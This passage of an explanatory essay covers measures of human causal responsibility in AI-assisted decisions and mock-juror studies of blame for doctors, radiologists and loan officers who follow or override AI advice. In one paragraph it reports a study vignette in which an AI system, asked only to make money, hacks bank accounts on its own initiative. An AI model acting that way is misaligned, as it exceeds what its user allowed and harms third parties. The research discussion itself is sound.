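Suppose someone knows the system's data, analysis and recommendation for each application and tries to predict the final decision. If the loan officer accepts every recommendation, no uncertainty remains. If her decisions have nothing to do with the system, knowing about it doesn't help. Douer and Meyer define her share as the uncertainty that remains, divided by the total:

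share = *H*(decision | system) / *H*(decision).

A share of 0 means the system's variables fully determine the decisions, and a share of 1 means the decisions are independent of them.

A bank that stores only the recommendations can still calculate an upper limit on the reviewer's share, because knowing more about the system never increases the average uncertainty about the decision. For example, if an officer overrides whenever the displayed score is within five points of the cut-off, the bank will count those overrides as her own contribution until it includes the score in the calculation.

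Here is the calculation for a system that recommends declining 30% of applications and an officer who reverses 2% of the declines and 2% of the approvals, chosen at random:

1. She declines 30.8% of applications (0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.02), so her decisions have an entropy of 0.891 bits.
2. For someone who knows the recommendation, the only uncertainty is whether she reversed it. With a 2% chance of reversal, that is 0.141 bits.
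3. Her share is 0.141 / 0.891, or about 0.16.

Other rates of random reversal give these shares:

| Recommendations reversed | Officer's share |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 0.5% | 5% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 50% | 100% |
| All | 0% |

An officer who decides on every applicant by tossing a coin has a share of 100%. An officer who always does the opposite of what the system recommends has a share of 0%, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her decision.

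### Why random reversals count

The officer who reverses 2% of recommendations at random can do so without reading any files. Suppose a colleague reads every file, finds the system wrong on 2% of its declines and 2% of its approvals, and reverses exactly those. The colleague's share is also 0.16 if it is calculated from the recommendations alone.

The formula attributes to the person everything that the system's variables leave unexplained. Douer and Meyer assume that the combined system has no internal noise, so the remainder must come from the person. In a bank, it could also come from misclicks or from a manager who phones to get a friend's loan approved. A bank that uses the measure should report it alongside *d*′, which measures how well the officer tells wrong recommendations from right ones.

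Estimating the share also requires data from many decisions. An officer who reverses four of the day's 200 recommendations has a reversal rate of 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. Her share could therefore be between 5% and 32%.

### Predicting the share in advance

A designer can use the model before anyone starts work by assuming a perfectly rational reviewer who knows how accurate the system is. If the reviewer and the designers weigh errors the same way, her share depends mainly on whether she or the system is better at telling cases apart. Douer and Meyer illustrate this with a weapon system that needs a person's authorisation to fire. The reviewer's share falls below 20% once the system's *d*′ is more than double hers, and is very close to zero once it is more than triple. If the two are equally good, her share is 40–60% when both are accurate and 60–80% when both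 are poor, because a poor system gives even a poor reviewer little useful information.

The reviewer's share also rises if she and the designers disagree about which errors matter. A bank might tune its system so strongly to avoid bad loans that it recommends declining many sound applicants. A loan officer who cares more about those applicants should give less weight to the system's recommendations to decline, even if the system is more accurate than she is.

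Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because a person contributes much only if she adds something the system lacks, such as independent information. At the loan desk, that could be a letter the system cannot read.

In the model, it makes no difference whether a person must approve each action or can only stop it, because she has the same information in both cases. But in an experiment with 400 participants, Saad and Meyer (2025, *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*) found that people tended to contribute less when they supervised automation that made the decisions than when it only gave them advice.

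### Predicted, measured and felt shares

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on students who played factory inspectors. A rectangle appeared on a screen, and the student had to decide whether it represented an intact or a defective item. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how the system had classified the item.

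In the first experiment, 60 students worked with a weak system (*d*′ = 1) and an accurate one (*d*′ = 2.3). For half of the students, the lengths overlapped more, which made these students weak judges. In the second experiment, 30 weak judges used two accurate systems. One was tuned to the same priorities as the students, and the other was tuned so heavily toward catching defects that it also flagged 65% of the intact items.

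Afterwards the students rated their own contribution from 1 to 7, through statements such as "I could have similar performance without it".

| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
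| Weak (second experiment) | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six rows, the predicted and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98, so they rise and fall together, but the predictions can still be wrong. In both experiments, weak students who used an accurate system with the same priorities had a measured share more than 30 points above the prediction.

Those students overestimated their own ability. In the first experiment, they reached a *d*′ of 2.0 with the accurate system's help, while the system alone reached 2.3. Their extra share therefore made the decisions worse than if they had copied the light. A bank that tried to raise its officers' share as a goal in itself could also end up with worse decisions.

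Felt contribution had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured share across the six averages. But the students' opinion of the system influenced their ratings more than their measured share did. A loan officer who thinks the system is poor may therefore overstate her own part in a decision. The students also learned after every item whether they had been right, which loan officers seldom do, so officers may judge their own contribution less accurately. The students rated their contribution, not their guilt, and someone can feel guilty about a decision she hardly influenced.

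The 2019 paper misprints the formula for the uncertainty left in the decision. It subtracts the entropy of the decision from the joint entropy of decision and recommendation, when it should subtract the entropy of the recommendation, as the 2018 paper does.

### Two measures for one decision

An average share cannot settle a complaint about one application. Some cases need no calculation. For example, when a car brakes by itself, the driver's share is zero. For cases where the person chose the action, Douer and Meyer separate the choice from the information behind it.

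The measure for information compares three estimates of how likely something is, for example that a transaction is fraudulent. *S* uses only the system's output, *P* uses only what the person found out for herself, and *C* combines the two in the best possible way. Then

information share = *D*(*C*, *S*) / [*D*(*C*, *S*) + *D*(*C*, *P*)].

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two probability distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. To calculate it, one averages the two distributions, takes the entropy of that average, subtracts the mean of their entropies, and takes the square root. The person's information share is 0 if her own evidence adds nothing, in which case *C* equals *S*, and 1 if the system adds nothing.

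The measure for the choice compares the expected payoff *U* of the chosen action with that of the best one available:

reasonableness = *e*^*U*(chosen) / *e*^*U*(best).

The best action always scores 1, and worse ones score less.

Douer and Meyer work through a case in which a person overrides a correct warning. The system looks for signals, which make up 20% of all cases. It flags 69% of signals and 7% of other cases.

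1. The system flags this case. On that information alone, the chance of a signal is 72%.
2. The person sees strong evidence against a signal. On her evidence alone, the chance is 1%.
3. The two together give a chance of 8%.
4. The combined estimate is 0.58 away from the system's and 0.16 away from the person's, so her information share is 0.58 / 0.74, or about 79%.

In the example, a reviewer dismisses a warning that turns out to be right. A correct decision earns 10 points, acting on a false warning loses 10, and missing a signal loses 20. Dismissing the warning had an expected value of 7.6 points and acting on it −8.4, so the override scores 100% for reasonableness. A reasonable person in her position would still miss a signal 8% of the time.

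The system was generally better at detection than she was, with a *d*′ of 2.0 to her 1.5, but here her evidence was strong enough to outweigh its warning. Douer and Meyer suggest using the same method on the ignored warning at UBS. An investigator would need to know how often the bank's system raised false alarms and how well employees could detect fraud without the system.

The 79% describes what an ideal reasoner would have done with the evidence. The figure would be the same if she had ignored what she saw and followed the system, so it cannot show how she reached her decision.

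### What changes the scores

The reasonableness score depends on the units of the payoffs. In one of Douer and Meyer's cases, the two actions are nearly tied, and the slightly worse one scores 78%. Multiplying every payoff by ten would lower that score to less than 10% without changing anything about the decision. The same action scores 100% whatever the units, but the other scores mean little unless someone has fixed the scale, for instance by checking how often competent officers choose each option in similar cases.

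The scores also depend on what the reviewer found out. Suppose 5% of the system's recommendations to decline are wrong. The file contains a letter contradicting the system's data for 60% of the wrong recommendations and 1% of the right ones. Once the officer has read such a letter, the chance that the recommendation is wrong rises from 5% to 76%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she should override, and accepting scores below 100%. If she never opens the letter, she still puts the chance at 5%. Her information share is then zero, and accepting scores 100%, which is higher than if she had read the letter.

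An investigator can correct for this by calculating the score twice, once with what the reviewer knew and once with what she could have learned in the time she had. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) similarly judge an AI system by the knowledge it ought to have. Their method scores an action's blameworthiness by how much more likely it makes a bad outcome than some reference action would. If officers working alone would wrongly decline 3% of applicants, and officers using the system wrongly decline 5%, then introducing the system scores 0.02, with a discount for any savings. The bank receives that score because it introduced the system.

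Their rules for single outcomes are less convincing. They consider a system that decides easy cases itself and refers uncertain ones to a person. If a person alone would have avoided the error, responsibility goes to the AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism. If a person would have made the same error, the reviewer is responsible whenever the system referred the case to her. Under these rules, the officer who first chose to approve and then deferred to the recommendation would bear no responsibility, because she would have been right on her own, while a reviewer who made a mistake that any person would have made would bear all of it.

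Any calculation for a single decision also needs error rates that a bank may not have. If contradictory letters were in 5% of the files with correct recommendations, rather than 1%, reading one would raise the chance of an error only to 39%, and accepting would become the better choice. Few banks could say which figure is correct. Douer and Meyer recommend checking how the results change with the assumptions, and in this case changing the rate from 1% to 5% reverses the verdict on the officer.

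The worked example also assumes that the person and the system observe different, uncorrelated information. An officer who reads the same out-of-date debt record as the system adds no independent evidence, and combining the two estimates would count the record twice.

The average share also requires conditions to stay the same. Suppose an officer reverses 4% of recommendations at random in the morning and none in the afternoon, with equal numbers of applications in each. Her share for the whole day is 16%, but it is 27% in the morning and zero in the afternoon. The afternoon figure applies to a decline signed at 15:51. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, extended the model to changing conditions. They found that a person's share is sensitive to changes in her ability, for example through fatigue, and they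 call this effect a "Responsibility Cliff".

### A cheese factory

A very small causal share doesn't stop others from blaming the reviewer. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli dairy with 30 milk tanks. When a tank runs empty, an alert appears in the control room and the operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and triggers a false alert. If the operator responds by pressing the button, he ruins the milk.

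There are 144 genuine alerts a day, so only about one alert in 3,900 is false. Operators estimated that 90% of the time they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty. Even when an operator believes the tank still holds milk, the alert is right 99.8% of the time. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and climbing up to inspect an empty one costs 750 in lost production. The operator should therefore press the button every time, which makes his share zero.

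Douer and colleagues described a case to five people at the dairy. An operator complied with a false alert on a busy morning, and the factory lost milk worth 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator among the five thought the man had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held him fully responsible. They said he should have consulted the supervisor, who had filled the tank involved half an hour earlier.

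The model allowed the operator only two options, pressing the button or inspecting the tank, so it doesn't directly address the managers' complaint. But its figures suggest that routinely calling the supervisor would hardly pay. It would prevent one loss in about 3,900 calls, saving a little over one shekel per call. Five opinions from one factory are only anecdotal evidence, but the managers seem to have judged the operator by a loss he had no good reason to expect.

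Their judgement would be fairer if he had filled the tank himself half an hour earlier and remembered doing so. He would then have had a good reason to check, and pressing the button would have been a mistake. But his average share would still be zero, because he pressed the button after every alert.

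## How jurors and other observers assign blame

The dairy managers already knew the milk was spoiled when they judged the operator. Likewise, a malpractice jury hears about a doctor's decision only after a patient has been hurt. Researchers study such judgements by giving groups of readers short written cases, called vignettes, that differ in one detail, and then comparing the groups' answers.

### A chemotherapy dose

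*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 US adults judged a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual dose five times as large. The doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose, and the patient was always harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

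In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in the US and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
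|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, doctors who followed the AI's advice scored 1.22 points higher than those who went against it, whichever dose they gave. Giving the standard dose raised the score by only 0.68 points. Doctors who received unusual advice therefore scored slightly higher by accepting it, although Price, Gerke and Cohen had argued that the law protects doctors who keep to standard care.

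In 2023, the AI's support raised American participants' ratings of the doctor by only 0.42 points. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the wording of the question had also changed, to refer to "reasonably careful medical practitioners". Among the German physicians, the AI's support made a significant difference only when the doctor gave the unusual dose. In all four groups, the doctor who rejected standard advice received the lowest rating.

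These ratings don't show that people want doctors to obey AI. As Tobia and colleagues point out, the AI's advice was right in both cases where the doctor rejected it and wrong in both cases where the doctor accepted it. Participants may have objected to the doctor ignoring correct advice, whoever gave it. The 2021 analysis excluded about a third of the people who completed the survey, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but including them did not change the result.

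### A missed brain bleed

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in a suit against a radiologist. About half read that the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and the rest that the radiologist had missed a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient, meaning that they thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care:

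| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist missed the bleed but the AI flagged it, the share of participants who sided with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher than when no AI was used. When the AI also missed the bleed, that didn't significantly help the radiologist unless participants learned the AI's error rate.

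Disclosing error rates helped the radiologist in every comparison. The effect was large for the bleed, at 16 points when the AI had missed it and 24 when the AI had found it. For the cancer, the effect was 7 and 6 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 136 people in each group.

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein says that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. This explanation fits the case where the radiologist dismissed the AI's flag, but it fits less well where the AI also missed the bleed, because a 1% error rate makes the AI look reliable. Participants in that second case may have concluded that the bleed must have been hard to see if such a good system missed it.

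#### What the error rates mean

Both rates are easy to misread. The 1% is a *false omission rate*, meaning that 1% of the scans the AI clears contain a bleed. If one scan in a hundred contains a bleed, a system that cleared every scan without analysing it would also have a false omission rate of 1%.

The 50% is a *false discovery rate*, the share of flagged scans that contain no bleed. A good system can have this rate, even though it sounds like a coin toss. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans contain a bleed, and the AI flags 90 of them along with 90 clear scans. Half its flags are wrong, but it has found 90% of the bleeds and flagged fewer than 1% of the clear scans.

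A 50% rate also means that half the flags are right, and a patient's lawyer could argue that this made a flag a strong reason to look again. The mock jurors did not hear that argument, so disclosing the rate in court might help a hospital less than it did in this study.

### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

The same laboratory then tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The patient received a stroke drug that can worsen bleeding and suffered permanent brain damage.

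When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The 95% interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that 53% is close to the result for a radiologist who used no AI.

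Participants may have valued the independent first judgement or the extra effort. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because no participant read about a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the flag. The result also does not show that reading twice prevents errors. The radiologist in the scenario missed the bleed both times, and in the heart-sound trial, doctors who made their own judgement first were no more accurate overall.

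A recorded first judgement could also count against a reviewer. The radiologist's first reading matched the final one, whereas the loan officer in the full decision record first chose to approve the application and then accepted the recommendation to decline it. A juror could see her first answer as evidence that she had thought about the application, or that she knew the right answer and abandoned it. The experiment covers only a reviewer who stuck to a wrong answer.

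In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says hospitals face a trade-off because a second reading takes more time but lowers the risk of liability if the radiologist misses something.

### Outside medicine

Observers can also punish people for how they respond to advice. In an experiment reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), some people received advice from an AI or a person before choosing whether to act selfishly. Evaluators could then spend some of their own money to punish them.

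Evaluators punished selfish people less if they had followed selfish advice, and more if they had ignored advice to be generous, than if they had received no advice. They punished people equally whether the advice came from an AI or a person, but considered them more responsible for following selfish advice when it came from an AI. As in the radiology results, going against good advice made things worse for the person who did it, although these people chose to be selfish, while the radiologist made an honest mistake.

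Judges may be an exception. In one set of American experiments, a judge gave a repeat drunk driver probation, and the driver then killed a pedestrian. Participants blamed the judge slightly more when an algorithm had given advice, whether the judge followed or rejected it, than when the judge had decided alone. The two increases did not differ significantly, and a later sample showed no significant increase in either case. Some participants seemed to think a judge who agreed with the algorithm had not used independent judgement, which may matter more for a judge than for a radiologist.

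*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) summarises research with a different result. In scenarios from courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare, people held a racially biased decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed. A human adviser reduced responsibility by about the same amount. Sharing a decision with an AI may therefore reduce blame for someone accused of bias but not for a judge who assessed a danger wrongly, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure of this.

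People can also reduce their blame by handing over the whole task. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants at a German university could do a task themselves or delegate it, and the result affected another participant's pay. Those who delegated to a machine were blamed less for a bad result than if they had caused it themselves, but delegating to a person did not reduce blame. Those who delegated had no output to review, so a loan officer who signs each decision is in a weaker position than they were to blame the machine.

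### Blame for the AI, the developer and the employer

How much blame a user receives depends partly on who else is involved. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, they rated the AI's blame at 47 and the user's at 87.

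When a further experiment added the developer to the story, participants rated the developer as a major cause and the user as less of a cause than before, but their ratings of the AI did not fall. A reviewer may therefore look more important in an investigation that considers only the reviewer and the software than in one that also names the developer. However, the user in this story gave the AI instructions, whereas a reviewer responds to its recommendations.

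When jurors divide damages, the shares must add up to the full amount, and an AI cannot pay a share. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI, and a third of them assigned some to the AI. After being told that an AI is not a legal person, participants divided the fault again, and often shifted the AI's share to the victim and the user.

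If a juror assigns 20% of the fault to the AI and then has to reassign it, the obvious candidates are the companies that built and deployed the system, since they chose how it would work. If the juror moves it to the user instead, the user is blamed for fault the juror had attributed to the machine, which may be one way users end up in the moral crumple zone. A court could reduce this risk by explaining, before jurors divide the fault, that they should consider the system's defects when judging the developer and the deployer.

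In the last part of that experiment, some participants learned of a rule under which a small change in fault can produce a large change in compensation. A calculator showed them the financial effect of the fault percentages they assigned. They rarely changed their view of who was at fault. Those who did usually justified the change with a new argument or factual assumption unrelated to the rule, so their stated reasons may not have been their real ones.

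Outside a courtroom, blame does not have to add up to 100%. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues asked 501 people to imagine that they had poisoned a friend with a mushroom that an AI app had misidentified. They blamed themselves and the app about equally, and the developers less. People who blamed the app more did not blame themselves less. Those who thought they could have spotted the mistake tended to blame themselves more, which fits the principle that a reviewer's responsibility depends on what she could have known.

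This experiment, with 501 people, did not reproduce the same group's earlier finding that showing people visual explanations of the app's classifications reduced their blame of the app. Developers therefore have little reason to expect adding explanations to shift blame away from their systems.

### Outcome bias

*Outcome bias* means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. *Hindsight bias* is the related tendency to think afterwards that the outcome was easier to predict than it was.

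Overriding a correct AI can look especially bad to jurors. If a radiologist misses a bleed without AI, a juror has to imagine how a better doctor would have found it. If the AI flagged the bleed, the right answer is already on the record, and the juror can easily imagine the radiologist accepting it, even though at the time the flag was one of many, some of which were wrong.

Jurors also see an unrepresentative sample of overrides. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 40 AI flags in a year and is right about 38 of them. Those 38 patients have no injury to sue over, so a jury will only hear about one of the other two. The 38 correct overrides are relevant to whether dismissing flags was reasonable, but jurors can consider them only if someone kept a record.

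Some of the higher blame for overriding is reasonable, however, because a radiologist who sees a correct flag has more information than one who works without AI and can fairly be expected to do better. The bleed experiments cannot show how much of the 17-point increase is justified, because the patient was harmed in every version. To measure outcome bias, researchers would have to tell some participants that the radiologist dismissed the same flag and the patient was fine.

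Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose AI assistant gave warnings, and varied whether the driver crashed. On a 200-point scale, participants rated the active assistant 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided a crash than when the driver crashed. Their rating of the driver hardly changed, so outcome bias in this experiment gave the AI extra credit without adding blame for the driver.

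Participants also rated the driver 28 points less responsible for a crash when the assistant was active. Longin and colleagues report that participants did not share responsibility between the driver and a warning device that had no AI. But the driver's responsibility rating still fell by 17 points in that experiment, which was smaller, so the contrast between AI and ordinary tools may be weaker than they suggest.

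### Would a better log change the verdict?

The evidence on how logs affect blame is indirect, because none of these experiments showed observers the same decision with different logs. For example, none compared a 20-second review with a six-minute one, or an override that had a written reason with one where the reason field was blank.

The experiment on reading the scan twice comes closest to testing how a detailed decision record affects blame, because participants learned about a step that such a record would contain. It suggests that evidence of independent work can protect a reviewer who overrides correct advice. But participants read about that step as a fact in a story, whereas in court the evidence for it might be an audit trail entry that the other side's expert disputes.

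The other relevant experiment, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), measured radiologists' decisions instead of jurors' opinions. The radiologists decided whether patients needed a follow-up scan after a chest X-ray. The researchers told them in one session that the AI's results would stay on file, and in another that the results would be deleted.

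Eight of the X-rays showed no cancer, but the AI wrongly labeled them abnormal. Radiologists ordered unnecessary follow-up for 86.0% of these when they thought the results would be kept and 80.5% when they thought they would be deleted. The difference was statistically significant, but with only five radiologists, it amounts to about two of the 40 readings. For cancers that the AI missed, the difference was in the same direction but not significant.

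The result is weak evidence that people defer more when their disagreement will be on record. If the effect is real, adding detailed logging could make a bank's officers more reluctant to override the AI, even if the log would later help them explain their decisions.

Researchers could test this directly by giving four groups a description of the loan officer's mistaken decision to decline the loan. The descriptions would vary the review time and whether she wrote a reason, and each group would be asked how much blame she deserves. To detect a rise from 55% to 65% in the share of people who blame her, researchers would need roughly 370 people in each group being compared. They should run the same test on an override, because a written reason may reduce blame more for someone who overrode the system than for someone who followed it.

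### The incentive to defer

A doctor who follows AI advice mainly to avoid blame is practising a form of defensive medicine. In Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says that radiologists have a reason to go along with AI, since contradicting it will count against them if they turn out to be wrong. Patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

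Tobia and colleagues explain that the size of the incentive depends on the chance that a decision causes harm and the chance of liability if it does. Suppose the radiologist's chance of losing a suit in the brain-bleed case equaled the share of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist, which was 73% after overriding the AI and 50% after agreeing with it. Overriding would then reduce the radiologist's legal risk only if it made harm at least 31% less likely. If it made harm only 20% less likely, overriding would benefit the patient but increase the radiologist's legal risk.

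Disclosing error rates does not remove this incentive, because it helps both the radiologist who agreed with the AI and the one who disagreed. In the bleed case, disclosure narrowed the gap between them from 23 points to 15. In the cancer case, the gap was 15 points without disclosure and 17 with it.

Deferring to an AI flag is sometimes right even if the reason is self-protection. If each flag has a 5% chance of being correct, following 20 of them means about 19 unnecessary checks for each bleed found, which may be justified because a bleed is so dangerous. But a false flag could keep a stroke patient from getting a drug that would have helped.

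Bail judges seem to respond to a similar incentive. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations reduce the consequences judges face for mistakes, though judges may also have treated them as expert opinion. In the drunk-driving experiments, however, following the algorithm did not protect the judge from public blame, so judges may be deferring to get protection that the public would not give them.

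Doctors are seeing headlines such as *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). According to *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), the American Medical Association called in November for laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. The association also wants hospitals and other organisations that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for the harmful errors that result. That would shift more of the liability to whoever chose the system, but protecting only doctors who follow the AI would increase their incentive to defer to it.

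### What a vignette leaves out

Mock jurors usually read a page or two and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, see documents and listen to lawyers who disagree about what the evidence means. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that a trial would normally include one expert in favour of following the AI and another against it. Either expert could change how jurors interpret a flag or an error rate.

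Some studies have come closer to the conditions of a real trial. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, sent a DVD of a malpractice trial to a national sample of adults eligible for jury service. *Diverging Decisions?*, a study of verdict procedures, had 300 people deliberate in 58 juries. Studying deliberation takes many participants because each jury produces only one group verdict.

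Deliberation could make the effect of a detail larger or smaller. Suppose each member of a 12-person jury had a 75% chance of initially favouring the patient if the radiologist read the scan once and a 53% chance if the radiologist read it twice, using the figures from the double-reading experiment. Suppose also that every jury adopted the view of its initial majority. About 94% of juries would then start with a majority for the patient after a single reading, compared with 47% after a double reading, so a 22-point difference between individuals would become a 47-point difference between juries. But one juror who understood the false discovery rate might explain it to the rest and change the result.

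Vignettes also make the facts certain. Participants know that the AI was right, that the radiologist looked once, and that the missed bleed caused the damage. In a real case the two sides may dispute all of these facts, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Mock verdicts can still influence settlements, since lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury to decide.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. The article also recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, giving a better reason than the fact that the system produced it. The review describes this advice as consistent with research on how people use such systems. English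 judges normally decide negligence claims without a jury, so these cases will test how judges treat such records, but not whether American jurors would treat them the same way.
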